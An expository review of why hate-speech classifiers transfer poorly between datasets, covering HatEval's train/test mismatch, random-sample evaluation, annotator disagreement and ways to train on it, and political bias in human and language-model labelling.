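HatEval's official test set differs so much from its training set that the two behave like separate datasets. Bourgeade and colleagues trained five language models on HatEval's training tweets about immigrants, and the models scored only 38 to 42 on the matching test set. The same models scored 57 to 69 when trained on Founta, a different dataset, so the usual transfer gap was effectively reversed.

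Atapattu, Herath and colleagues (2020) found a likely reason in *Automated Detection of Cyberbullying Against Women and Immigrants and Cross-domain Adaptability*, where they counted how often tweets with certain hashtags and insults were labelled "hate". Tweets with one hashtag that called for a wall on the US border were labelled "hate" 100% of the time in the training data and about 20% of the time in the test data. Seemann and colleagues observed that every HatEval tweet with such a hashtag is labelled as hate, but this fits only the training data. The hashtag was also one of the organisers' search terms, according to *Towards Interpretable Multilingual Detection of Hate Speech against Immigrants and Women* (2020), so it was bound to be common in the data.

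Atapattu and colleagues then merged all 13,000 English tweets, shuffled them and split them again in the original proportions. After the new split, about 60% of the tweets with the hashtag in each part were labelled hate. Their system, three DistilBERT classifiers that vote, scored a macro-F1 of 0.73 on the new test set, up from 0.49 on the official one. The score of the system that won the contest rose from 0.65 to the same level.

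Shuffling removes any difference between the two sets, in text or labels, so the improvement doesn't show which kind of difference caused the problem. The later tweets may have used the hashtag more mildly, for example in news or jokes, in which case the annotators could have followed one rule throughout. The annotators may also have stopped treating the slogan itself as hateful. The figures do suggest some change in the text. For the combined rate to be 60%, about half of the tweets with the hashtag must be in the test set, which holds less than a quarter of all the tweets.

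Two members of the team also read 299 of the tweets that their system had misclassified. They found the original label doubtful in only about 3% of them, and most often attributed the system's mistakes to missing context. That is far below the 56% in the HateXplain audit, but they counted a label as an error only when both doubted it. Their check also can't settle the question about the hashtag, since a reader might accept either label for a tweet that is little more than a slogan. To settle it, someone would have to mix training and test tweets with the hashtag and label them again without knowing which set each came from.

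### Tweets chosen at random

A random sample is a fairer test if keyword searches distort a dataset. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses 240,000 tweets chosen at random from 21 September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled every tweet, and on average 0.7% were hateful.

The team tested publicly available classifiers and two small language models, and reported average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. Average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on existing research datasets, and 87.2% on HateCheck. But it falls as hate gets rarer, even if the classifier is just as good at telling hateful comments from harmless ones. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of hateful comments and 5% of harmless ones. If 30% of comments are hateful, a typical share for research datasets, its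 precision is 87%. If 0.7% are hateful, its precision is 10%. The drop from 40% to 9.4% could therefore come largely from rarity, and it overstates how much worse the classifiers were at recognising hate in the random tweets. For a moderator, the low figure is still the relevant one, because most of the flagged tweets would be harmless.

Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers struggled not only because hateful tweets were rare but also because they confused offensive tweets with hateful ones. Among the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each language or country scored as most hateful, an average of 32% were offensive but not hateful. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language. A dataset made up mostly of hateful and neutral comments gives a classifier few examples from which to learn the difference between hateful and offensive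 ones.

The groups under attack also differed from those in the research datasets. In the German sample, 66% of the hate targeted political groups. One tweet, for example, called the Greens vermin. In many research datasets, attacks on political groups are not labeled as hate speech, so a classifier that misses such tweets may be correct under the rules used to label its training data. Here too, the effects of different text and different labeling rules overlap.

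In their review, Yin and Zubiaga treat biased sampling as one of several obstacles, along with the small size of many datasets, the slang and irregular spelling of social media, and hate expressed without any obvious slur. They don't rank any one cause first. Most of the experiments they compared trained a classifier on one team's dataset and tested it on another's, which changes the text, the labeling rules and the annotators all at once.

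## Fourth view: annotators read the same comment differently

Two teams could collect the same comments and write the same rules but still end up with different labels, because their annotators judged the comments differently. On this view, much of what looks like label noise is honest disagreement, and a classifier does worse on a new dataset partly because it learned one group's opinions and is tested against another's.

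Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argued that researchers should stop treating such differences as a defect. She called them "human label variation" rather than "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two answers cannot both be right. Variation arises when a comment is ambiguous, when an annotator is unsure, or when people see the comment differently. Plank counted slips of attention as errors, not variation. She wrote that telling the two apart remained an open problem, and the case for the fourth view depends on solving it.

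### Asking for opinions or enforcing a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguished two ways to label data. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions, and disagreement is part of the result. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one written policy whatever they think of it, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. A researcher who studies what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a platform that enforces its own policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argued that most teams had chosen neither approach, so their labels don't capture a range of opinions or follow one rule consistently.

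They illustrated the difference with 60 people, randomly divided into three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 tweets from Davidson's dataset as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa in the table corrects for chance as Cohen's does, but works for more than two annotators.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the tweet was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
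| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators given a short definition agreed with each other no more than annotators asked for their own opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about. Many hate-speech datasets were labelled using a short definition, so their annotators were probably giving their own opinions too, whatever the team intended.

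The experiment is also evidence against carelessness as the main cause. Careless people make mistakes even with detailed guidelines, yet two annotators who had the guidelines disagreed on only 6.3% of tweets, compared with 26.1% in the opinion group. If careless mistakes were equally common in both groups, they would explain roughly a quarter of the opinion group's disagreement. The share could be larger if long guidelines also made people read more carefully.

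### Sorting disagreements by cause

Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, studied why annotators disagreed about tweets. The tweets came from a dataset on Covid-19, US presidential elections and Black Lives Matter, in which five crowd workers had marked each tweet as offensive or not. A trained linguist read 2,574 tweets on which the workers had split three to two or four to one, and listed one or more causes for each disagreement. The linguist listed several causes for about 40% of the tweets, and the table counts only the first.

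| Cause | Typical tweets | Split 3–2 | Split 4–1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | divisive topics, swear words, threats | 996 | 703 | 1,699 (66%) |
| Ambiguity | sarcasm, metaphor, rhetorical questions, reported speech | 302 | 201 | 503 (20%) |
| Missing information | links, unexplained pronouns, unfamiliar slang | 218 | 142 | 360 (14%) |
| Carelessness | a plainly harmless tweet marked as offensive | 2 | 10 | 12 (0.5%) |

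In datasets like this one, looking for careless mistakes would settle almost none of the disputes. The figure of 0.5% is probably too low for hate-speech data in general, though, because the dataset's creators used strict quality checks to exclude careless workers. The linguist also counted a label as careless only when it was clearly wrong, so a slip on a borderline tweet would have gone into another category.

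The 66% for subjectivity is also uncertain, because the linguist did not know who the workers were and had to infer their motives from the tweets. Sandri and colleagues assumed personal bias was the likely cause when a tweet touched on a divisive subject, and all three of the dataset's topics are divisive. They attributed 729 of the 1,756 disputed tweets in the test set to personal bias. A second linguist independently sorted 200 of the tweets, and the two agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.591). Even so, the linguists would have had to misjudge a very large number of tweets for carelessness to be the main cause.

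Sandri and colleagues then trained BERT on tweets that at least four of the five workers had labelled the same way, and tested it on each kind of disputed tweet. It matched the majority label on 65% of the disputed tweets in the personal-bias category and 76% of those in the swearing category. The 76% overstates BERT's performance, because its F1 was 89 out of 100 for the offensive tweets with swear words and only 40 for the harmless ones. BERT had largely learned to treat swearing as offensive, which is what the workers disagreed about.

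Adding tweets with three-to-two annotator splits to the training data made little difference when the classifier was tested on tweets from the same collection. F1 on disputed tweets changed by at most 1.5 points in either direction, whether the team added all of the split tweets or only those where the disagreement had one kind of cause.

### Different labels for the same highlighted words

Disputes are also common in HateXplain. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, the three annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. On 405 of the 950 disputed test posts, every annotator chose "hate" or "offensive" rather than "normal", so they agreed that the post was bad but disagreed about how bad it was.

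HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels, which offers an unusual way to test whether carelessness caused these disputes. An annotator who misread a post should tend to highlight different words from one who read it properly. HateXplain measures the overlap between two annotators as the number of words both highlighted divided by the number at least one of them highlighted. If one person highlights four words and another five, with three in common, the overlap is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5.

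Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels for these 405 posts, 73.1% had an overlap of at least 0.3 in the words they highlighted, which the researchers called substantial, and 58.2% had an overlap above 0.5. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs with different labels and 0.568 for pairs with the same label, a difference that could be due to chance. So annotators who disagreed about the label focused on the same parts of the post about as much as annotators who agreed.

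This is good evidence against misreading but weaker evidence against other mistakes. An overlap of 0.3 is a low threshold, which two people who highlight six and seven words can reach with three in common. Many annotators would highlight a slur if the post contained one, even if they then clicked the wrong button or had forgotten the instructions. The test also leaves out the other 545 disputed posts, on which at least one person had chosen "normal". The researchers acknowledged that three votes per post cannot rule out error, because one annotator who misread the post could produce any two-to-one split.

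For HateXplain, though, it is hard to say what would count as a labeling error, because Khurana and colleagues found little in its published rules beyond a list of target groups.

### People who repeat their own answers

Asking the same person twice, as Gordon and colleagues did with toxic comments, is a more direct way to separate slips from opinions. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, did this for sexism. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect label every comment in it. They mixed in 450 comments with an obvious answer, and each annotator got at least 95% of those right. They also included 96 comments that the annotators had already labelled in an earlier batch. Annotators repeated their own answer 93.4% of the time, but the three who labelled each comment disagreed with one another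 on 34.1% of all comments.

Slips alone would produce far fewer splits. If three annotators share an opinion and each slips with probability *q*, they split with probability 3q(1 − q). That is one and a half times 2q(1 − q), the probability that one person gives two different answers to the same comment. People contradicted themselves 6.6% of the time, so slips should split the three on about 10% of comments, less than a third of the actual rate. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 96 repeated comments.

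The annotators also differed in how readily they called comments sexist. Among the three Moroccans, the share ranged from 33% to 55%. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggested that the annotators had different thresholds. But the obvious comments did not test borderline judgement, and someone who consistently misapplied a guideline would pass both checks. If that happened, some of the splits are systematic label noise rather than differences of view.

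Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators had detailed guidelines, with eight types of sexism and examples of each, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.53. Written rules do not always produce the agreement that Röttger and colleagues saw. One likely reason is that Bazaid and Zubiaga searched for videos about marriage, work and women's dress rather than for insults, so a lot of the sexism in the comments is indirect.

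Some differences between annotators come from who they are. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, asked 170 people to label hate speech and found that age and personality were related to the labels they chose. Annotators' politics may matter too, especially for hostile remarks about political parties.

### Training on the disagreement

A majority vote discards the minority's answers. If those answers are honest opinions, a classifier might learn more from labels that keep them. Researchers keep them in two main ways.

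One way to train a classifier on annotators' disagreement is to use soft labels, which give it the proportions of the vote. If two of three annotators call a post hateful and one calls it offensive, the training target is 67% hate and 33% offensive, instead of "hate". Another is to use a per-annotator model, which has a shared language model and a separate output, or head, that learns to predict how each annotator would label a comment. Yuan and Rizoiu's system has the same structure, but with one head for each dataset.

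*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* trained BERT on HateXplain in both ways and compared the results with ordinary training on majority labels. The per-annotator model had 106 heads, one for each annotator who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and it averaged all the heads to get its answer. The table shows the percentage of test posts on which each model matched the majority label.

| Test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-annotator model |
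|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.1 | 69.1 | 68.8 |
| Unanimous | 80.1 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| Disputed | 57.9 | 57.7 | 54.5 |
| Disputed, with an "offensive" majority | 45.4 | 46.2 | 24.5 |

Neither method raised accuracy on the disputed posts, and the per-annotator model did clearly worse on those that most annotators had called offensive. Its only gain on disputed posts was lower confidence when it was wrong. On posts split between "hate" and "offensive", it gave its wrong answers an average probability of 0.495, compared with 0.710 for the model trained on majority labels.

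The result is only limited evidence against the fourth view, because the researchers scored every model against the majority label. The fourth view questions that label's authority, and where annotators split two to one, another three might well have reversed it. Plank had already criticised earlier research for the same practice, since most papers that introduced methods for learning from disagreement tested them against a single correct answer. Averaging 106 heads also works much like a majority vote, because the other heads outweigh those that learned a minority opinion. All three models gave the minority's answer on only about 30% of disputed posts.

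The per-annotator model did better in the study that popularised it. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) used the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 annotators labelled 27,665 posts. F1 against the majority label rose from 57.3 with ordinary training to 59.5 with one head per annotator. A separate BERT model for each annotator scored only 53.5, probably because each was trained only on the posts its annotator had labelled.

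The amount of data per annotator may explain why the two studies disagree. The Gab annotators had labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, while some heads in the HateXplain model learned from as few as 50. Davani and colleagues saw the same pattern in a dataset on emotions. With all 82 annotators, the per-annotator model beat ordinary training on two emotions out of six. When they kept only the 53 people who had labelled more than 1,000 texts, it did better on four, although most of the differences were within the normal variation between runs.

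Scoring against the spread of votes is fairer to these methods, but the results are still mixed. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and soft training on HateXplain with two kinds of BERT classifier that also learn from the highlighted words. The more accurate classifier matched the majority label on 70.4% of posts with either type of training. The researchers also measured the distance between the predicted and actual proportions of votes, where 0 is a perfect match. Soft training reduced that distance from 0.180 to 0.118 for one classifier and increased it from 0.125 to 0.139 for the other.

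Bazaid and Zubiaga found that, for two Arabic language models, soft labels usually brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on disputed comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. A model that became less certain about everything would show the same pattern. Neither soft labels nor per-annotator training clearly changed macro-F1. The models were also poor at recognising which comments annotators would disagree on, with an AUC of at most 0.672, compared with about 0.6 for a simple word-counting classifier.

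Modeling groups of annotators may work better than training on majority votes or modeling each annotator separately. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes models that group annotators who tend to agree and predict each group's label. These models did better than both alternatives and took less compute to train than one model per person. Grouping also gives each part of the model more examples to learn from, and having too few was the weak point of the HateXplain experiment.

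### A label that depends on who was hired

People who blame bad labels can accept most of this evidence and still say the labels are bad. A classifier needs a consistent target. If a comment's label depends on which three people read it, the label is unreliable for training, whether those people were careless or sincere. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) places hate speech between tasks with one true answer and questions of taste, such as a favourite ice cream flavour, and concludes that consistent training data requires some objectivity.

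Davani and colleagues, who want to preserve disagreement, described how sincere opinions turn into noise. Suppose two nearly identical sentences contain the same phrase. One goes to a panel in which most people find the phrase offensive, and the other to a panel in which most don't. Majority voting then gives the sentences opposite labels, although every annotator was consistent. The retweets with mismatched labels that Awal and colleagues found in Founta could have arisen this way.

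The reply is right about training, but the cause still matters because it determines the remedy. A second reader can correct a slip, but if the first label was an honest opinion, a second panel only replaces it with another opinion. To get a stable label, a team has to write guidelines detailed enough to settle the hard cases, or ask enough people to measure how opinion divides. Detailed guidelines make annotators consistent by having them apply the views of whoever wrote the guidelines. Measuring opinion takes far more people than the usual three. Röttger and colleagues estimated that a representative picture requires dozens or even hundreds of annotators per comment, and cited a project that had 641 people label only 15 examples.

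*From Ground Truth to Measurement* offers a way to choose between these remedies. Its statistical model attributes differences between labels to the difficulty of the item, the annotator's general leaning, momentary noise, and the fit between a particular annotator and a particular item. It also checks whether one shared truth or a separate truth for each annotator describes a task better.

Differences between annotators matter for the transfer gap when one team's annotators systematically judge comments differently from another's, since random differences of opinion lower the score on both datasets. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on the same data with labels from different groups of annotators. The models' performance differed significantly with the annotators' first language, age and education.

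Bazaid and Zubiaga's results suggest how large this effect can be. They had GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, label the Moroccan test comments. It agreed with two of the annotators 83% to 85% of the time, but with the third, who called far fewer comments sexist, only 73% of the time. The comments, guidelines and model were the same, so the choice of annotator alone changed the model's apparent accuracy by at least ten points. A majority vote of three annotators would normally reduce such differences, unless all three leaned the same way. Outsiders often can't check for this, because more than half of the datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed don't describe their annotators.

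## Partisan criticism labelled as hate

Suppose someone comments under a news story that voters for the fictional Harbour Party are parasites and the country would be better off without them. Remarks like this are common in political threads. The four views differ on why the comment might be labelled as hate in one dataset but not in another.

If an annotator labels a comment as hate because it calls Harbour voters "parasites", the label is a mistake under guidelines that cover only race, religion and sex. It is correct under guidelines that include political affiliation, as some teams' do. If the guidelines say only that hate attacks a group, the label is a matter of opinion, and a Harbour voter may find the comment hateful while a rival party's supporter finds it only rude.

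Differences between the training text and new text can cause errors even when every label is right. If a team finds its political comments by searching for insults, a classifier trained on them will learn to treat the Harbour Party's name as a sign of hate, much like "announcer" in the football example. It will then flag people who only ask about the party's tax plans.

### Datasets that protect political groups

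In *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (2022), Kennedy, Atari and colleagues had at least three annotators judge each post. The annotators marked dehumanising and violent speech, and the kind of group a post attacked. These kinds include political identification as well as gender, religion, nationality and ethnicity, according to *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian dataset that uses the same list. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) reduced the Gab labels to one, counting a post as hate if it degraded people or called for violence. Under that rule the Harbour comment would probably be hate.

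*Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) presents the Contextual Abuse Dataset, a set of about 25,000 labelled Reddit posts and comments that distinguishes three kinds of abuse. Identity-directed abuse attacks people for something fundamental, such as race, religion or gender. Affiliation-directed abuse attacks them for a group they have more or less chosen to join, such as a party, a trade union or a profession. Person-directed abuse attacks an individual. The dataset has 2,712 identity labels, 1,366 affiliation labels and 1,112 person labels. The Harbour comment would be affiliation-directed abuse.

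Two trained annotators read each Reddit thread in order, and the team discussed every disagreement with an expert. Before discussion, the annotators' kappa was 0.453 for affiliation-directed abuse, while the paper gives both 0.419 and 0.498 for identity-directed abuse. So annotators agreed about as well on attacks on parties and professions as on attacks on race or religion, at least when they had a separate category for the former and did not have to decide whether such attacks were "hate".

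Reading the whole thread also prevented some mistakes. One catchphrase on Reddit looks like an insult to Donald Trump, but people use it to mock his critics. An annotator who saw only a comment containing it could easily have labelled the comment an attack on Trump. Between 25% and 32% of the abuse labels depended on earlier comments in the thread, which annotators for most hate-speech datasets don't see.

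Datasets in other languages often label political hostility as hate. *HateBR* (2021), a set of 7,000 Instagram comments from Brazil, has a hate category called "partyism", which contains 496 of the dataset's 3,500 offensive comments. *K-HATERS* (2023), a set of 192,158 Korean news comments, lists an insulting name for a former president's supporters as an example of a hate word.

*Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024) describes a collection of Ethiopian tweets. Of the tweets with a labelled target, 53.4% attack political targets and 38.8% attack ethnic ones. Most Ethiopian parties have an ethnic base, so the two kinds of target often overlap. If the Harbour Party had an ethnic base, calling its voters parasites could also attack an ethnic group, and annotators might reasonably label it as hate under a definition that covers ethnicity but not politics.

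The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, by contrast, has no political category. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) lists its seven target groups as race, religion, origin, gender, sexuality, age and disability. Only 48 comments in the corpus are assigned to none of them. A classifier trained on it therefore gets very few examples of comments that attack only a political party, unless annotators stretched one of the seven categories to include them.

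| Dataset | Are political groups a target? | Probable label for the Harbour comment |
|---|---|---|
| Gab Hate Corpus | yes, in the same list as religion and ethnicity | hate |
| HateBR | yes, as "partyism" | offensive, with a hate category |
| HASOC 2019 | yes, as political opinion | hate |
| Contextual Abuse Dataset | yes, but apart from identity | affiliation-directed abuse |
| Waseem and Hovy | no | neither racist nor sexist |
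| HatEval | no, only women and immigrants | not hate |
| Measuring Hate Speech | no | no target category fits |

A shared definition doesn't settle the matter either. *ParsHate* takes its definition of hate from Waseem and Hovy, but Vidgen and colleagues name them as an example of researchers who leave affiliations out. Both teams describe hate as hostility towards people because of their identity, but they differ over whether that identity includes a person's party.

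Researchers who reuse a dataset can also erase the distinction its makers drew. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) merged the three kinds of abuse in the Contextual Abuse Dataset into one "toxic" class, and *Graphically Speaking* (2025) merged them into one "abusive" class. Attacks on affiliations, such as attacks on a party's voters, make up about a quarter of the labels in the merged class. A classifier trained on it learns to put these attacks in the same class as attacks on Muslims, although the original annotators labelled them differently.

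### A rule for name-calling in an election

In *Hate Towards the Political Opponent*, Grimminger and Klinger (2021) collected 382,210 tweets about the 2020 US presidential election, posted from six weeks before the vote to one week after. Annotators labelled 3,000 of these for their stance towards the candidates Trump, Biden and Kanye West, and for whether they were hateful or offensive.

The first guidelines used a general definition of hateful language. On the first 100 tweets, two annotators agreed on stance with a kappa above 0.8 but on hate with a kappa of −0.02, no better than chance. After a discussion of the disagreements, the guidelines were expanded, mainly with a rule that name-calling counts as hateful or offensive, including nicknames that accused Biden of dementia or Trump of being a con man. Kappa rose to 0.42 in the second round and, after another discussion, to 0.73 in the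 third. A third annotator who had not taken part in the discussions then reached 0.62 with one of the first two.

Each kappa was calculated from 100 tweets, of which perhaps a dozen were hateful, so the values are rough. Still, the rise from zero to 0.62 or more suggests that the annotators' early disagreements came mostly from a gap in the guidelines. Many readers would call these nicknames ordinary campaign mockery, but the new guidelines count them as hateful or offensive, so an annotator who marked them otherwise would be making an error. One of the three annotators then labelled the whole set, so her judgement decided every borderline case.

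| Tweets about the candidate | Trump | Biden |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 780 tweets, 12.9% hateful or offensive | 1,236 tweets, 11.4% |
| Against | 842 tweets, 18.5% | 404 tweets, 26.7% |

Trump's supporters and Biden's used hateful or offensive language at about the same rate. Grimminger and Klinger did not consider the 1.5-point difference significant, and chance could easily produce it in samples of this size. The 8-point difference between attacks on Biden and attacks on Trump is too large to be due to chance, but the way they collected the tweets could have caused it. Their search terms included four mocking nicknames, two for Biden and two for Kamala Harris, and none for Trump or Mike Pence. This brought in extra insults aimed at Democrats, and annotators then labelled many of them hateful under the new rule on name-calling. "Sleepy", from one of the nicknames, was among the ten words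 most typical of hateful tweets. Grimminger and Klinger themselves warned about this bias.

A classifier trained on these tweets could learn that criticism of Democrats is more likely to be hateful, even though every label follows the guidelines. The search and the labelling rule would each have done little harm alone, but together they produced a partisan pattern.

Even without search terms, a random sample of Gab posts would also contain many more attacks on one party than on the other, because many of the site's users are on the far right. *AbuseAnalyzer* (2020) counted political slurs in 7,601 Gab posts and found that most were aimed at Democrats.

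### Changing the harmless tweets

Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020), in *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, built datasets with a deliberate political slant. They started with 15,567 German tweets from the 2018 and 2019 GermEval contests, of which 5,147 were offensive. They kept the offensive tweets and replaced the others with tweets from left-wing, right-wing or politically neutral sources.

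To find left-wing and right-wing tweets, they chose seven accounts on each side, including politicians, party youth groups, extremist groups and partisan news sites. They looked for users who had retweeted at least four of the seven, and then for other accounts that many of those users retweeted. They dropped anyone who appeared on both sides. The neutral tweets came from Twitter's general stream, filtered by keyword. They then used a topic model to pick tweets so that each new set had the same mix of topics as the GermEval tweets it replaced.

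No annotator read the new tweets. The team labelled them all as not offensive, reasoning that members of a network would have reported any tweet that broke its norms and Twitter would have deleted it. The bias in this experiment therefore comes from the choice of tweets, not from annotators' politics. The labels may also contain some noise, because a right-wing network can tolerate tweets that GermEval's annotators would have called offensive.

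The team trained a small neural network from scratch on each version, so it could learn about words only from these tweets. For each version, they drew ten samples and split each one three ways, which gave 30 scores. When they replaced all the original harmless tweets, the average F1 was 84.8 out of 100 for the neutral version, 83.1 for the left-wing one and 78.7 for the right-wing one. The right-wing version scored lower than the others even when the team replaced only a third of the harmless tweets. The left-wing and neutral versions differed only when the team replaced all of them.

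Wich and colleagues were careful not to conclude that right-wing data makes classifiers worse. Much of the offensive material in GermEval may come from the far right. If so, harmless right-wing tweets would share its vocabulary and be harder to tell apart from it. Each network was also tested on the same mixture of tweets that it had trained on, so the scores show how hard each version was to learn, but don't directly measure how well the networks would transfer to another dataset.

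The team also used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word raises or lowers a classifier's output. One tweet, which GermEval's annotators had labelled as not offensive, said that Angela Merkel would have been history long ago if the people could elect the chancellor directly. The network trained on left-wing tweets gave it a 96% probability of being offensive, compared with 35% for the neutral version and 10% for the right-wing one. Merkel's name alone added 0.31 to the left-wing network's estimate but only 0.04 to the right-wing network's. The right-wing tweets mention Merkel often, so that network's training data included her name in many tweets labelled harmless. The German word for "chancellor" never appeared in the left-wing version's harmless tweets, and it also raised that network's estimate.

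The right-wing network made the opposite mistake on a tweet that used a German word for "do-gooder", which the far right uses to mock its opponents. Annotators had labelled the tweet as offensive, but the network gave it only a 9% probability of being offensive. The left-wing and neutral versions gave it 54% and 53%. The word was more common in the harmless right-wing tweets, which probably lowered the right-wing network's score.

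These are only two tweets, and the team picked them from among the errors. But they show how a classifier can come to treat a politician's name as a sign of hate even if no annotator mislabelled a remark about that politician.

### What annotators' own politics change

Comparing annotators with different politics could show whether sympathy for a party affects labels. Few datasets allow this, because teams rarely record their annotators' politics. Sandri and colleagues, for instance, could only guess that personal bias lay behind many disputed political tweets. The HateBR team tried to balance opinions from the start by choosing highly educated annotators of different political orientations, according to *Contextual-Lexicon Approach for Abusive Language Detection* (2021).

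Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked Americans about their politics and beliefs and had them rate how offensive and how racist posts were. In the first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained swear words but attacked no group, and five were harmless posts in African American English.

| Posts | Correlation between conservative politics and ratings |
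|---|---|
| Prejudice against Black people | −0.37 for "offensive", −0.44 for "racist" |
| Swear words, no group attacked | +0.17 for "offensive" |
| African American English | +0.08 for "racist", close to significance |

Conservatives rated the prejudiced posts as less offensive and the swearing as more offensive than liberals did. Because the difference depends on the type of post, a team can't correct for annotators' politics by shifting everyone's threshold. Beliefs mattered more than political labels, and people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the prejudiced posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57).

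The second study was closer to how datasets are usually built, with 173 people rating 571 posts and six people rating each post. Conservatives again rated posts in African American English as more racist and more offensive. For the prejudiced posts, racist beliefs were still significantly associated with the ratings, but political leaning no longer was. Such effects are hard to detect with only six ratings per post.

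None of the posts attacked a party, so the results can't show whether a Republican annotator would be quicker to call an attack on Republicans hateful. That seems a reasonable guess, and Sap and colleagues give good reason to think that beliefs affect labels, but the effect could be much larger or smaller for party politics. The studies also recorded whether annotators leaned liberal or conservative instead of which party they supported.

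Even a team that recorded its annotators' parties might not have enough people per comment to see the effect. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked for comments whose ratings split into two opposing camps, then checked whether any group of annotators could explain the split. In the data from the Sap study and in a larger toxicity dataset, both with about five people per comment, some comments stayed split however they grouped the annotators. They estimate that up to 20 annotators per comment, several times the usual three, are enough to link a split to a group reliably.

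A different kind of experiment changes the party named in the text and keeps the annotators the same. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer had ten people rate 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. They attached a randomly chosen party's name to some statements and none to others. People were more likely to rate a statement as positive if it seemed to come from the Greens, and as negative if it seemed to come from the far-right Freedom Party. The names of the two centrist parties had no effect. In a stance task like this, a party's reputation may help annotators interpret a vague statement. The same habit would be harder to defend in a hate-speech task, since naming a party does not make a remark hateful.

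### Language models as labellers

Teams increasingly use language models to label comments, so one model's sensitivity to party names could affect many datasets. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the Austrian experiment with two OpenAI models and two Meta Llama models. They gave each model all 200 statements with each of the four party names and with no party name, and ran everything ten times.

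The language models reacted to the names of all four parties, including the centrist ones, which had not affected people's labels. The Freedom Party's name made a "negative" label 17.2 percentage points more likely, and the Greens' name made a "positive" one 13.9 points more likely. These estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. With the one used in the original study, the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by about 46 points for language models and 22 points for people. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders also varied by party, with an alpha of 0.68 on statements that carried the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 on those that carried the Freedom Party's.

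Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, gave language models thousands of short descriptions of invented people, called personas, and had the models answer a political questionnaire as each one. For each model, they kept the 400 personas with the most extreme answers. The models then played these personas while judging 688 comments from the Contextual Abuse Dataset that attack political groups. The table shows the percentage of comments that two of the models called hateful when playing left-wing and right-wing personas.

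| Group attacked | Llama 3.1 8B, left | Llama 3.1 8B, right | Llama 3.1 70B, left | Llama 3.1 70B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 51.0 |
| Democrats | 54.8 | 41.5 | 64.9 | 49.0 |
| Republicans | 51.2 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 68.0 |
| Right-wingers | 56.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 | 75.9 |

The smaller model called more comments hateful when it played a left-wing persona, whichever side the comments attacked. The larger model was more likely to call comments hateful when they attacked the side it was playing. Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, showed the same pattern as the larger model, though the differences were smaller. With only three models from two companies, we can't be sure that model size caused the difference.

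Personas made little difference on ordinary hate speech. On 10,000 comments mostly about race, religion, gender and sexuality, the larger Llama's accuracy was 78.0% without a persona and averaged 78.3% with one. Agreement on these comments, measured by kappa, was 0.84 between personas from opposite corners of the political map and 0.88 between personas from the same corner. On the political comments, the figures were 0.41 and 0.58. Assigned politics therefore mattered most for attacks on parties and political camps, where even personas with similar politics agreed less.

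Civelli and colleagues treated all 688 comments as hateful, although the dataset's makers had labelled them affiliation-directed abuse and kept them separate from identity-directed abuse. A persona that declined to call a comment hateful was therefore counted as wrong even if it was applying a narrower definition. The test included no harmless political comments, so it can't show how often a persona would wrongly flag one. The personas were also chosen for being extreme, so the results show how far a model can be pushed, not how it labels by default.

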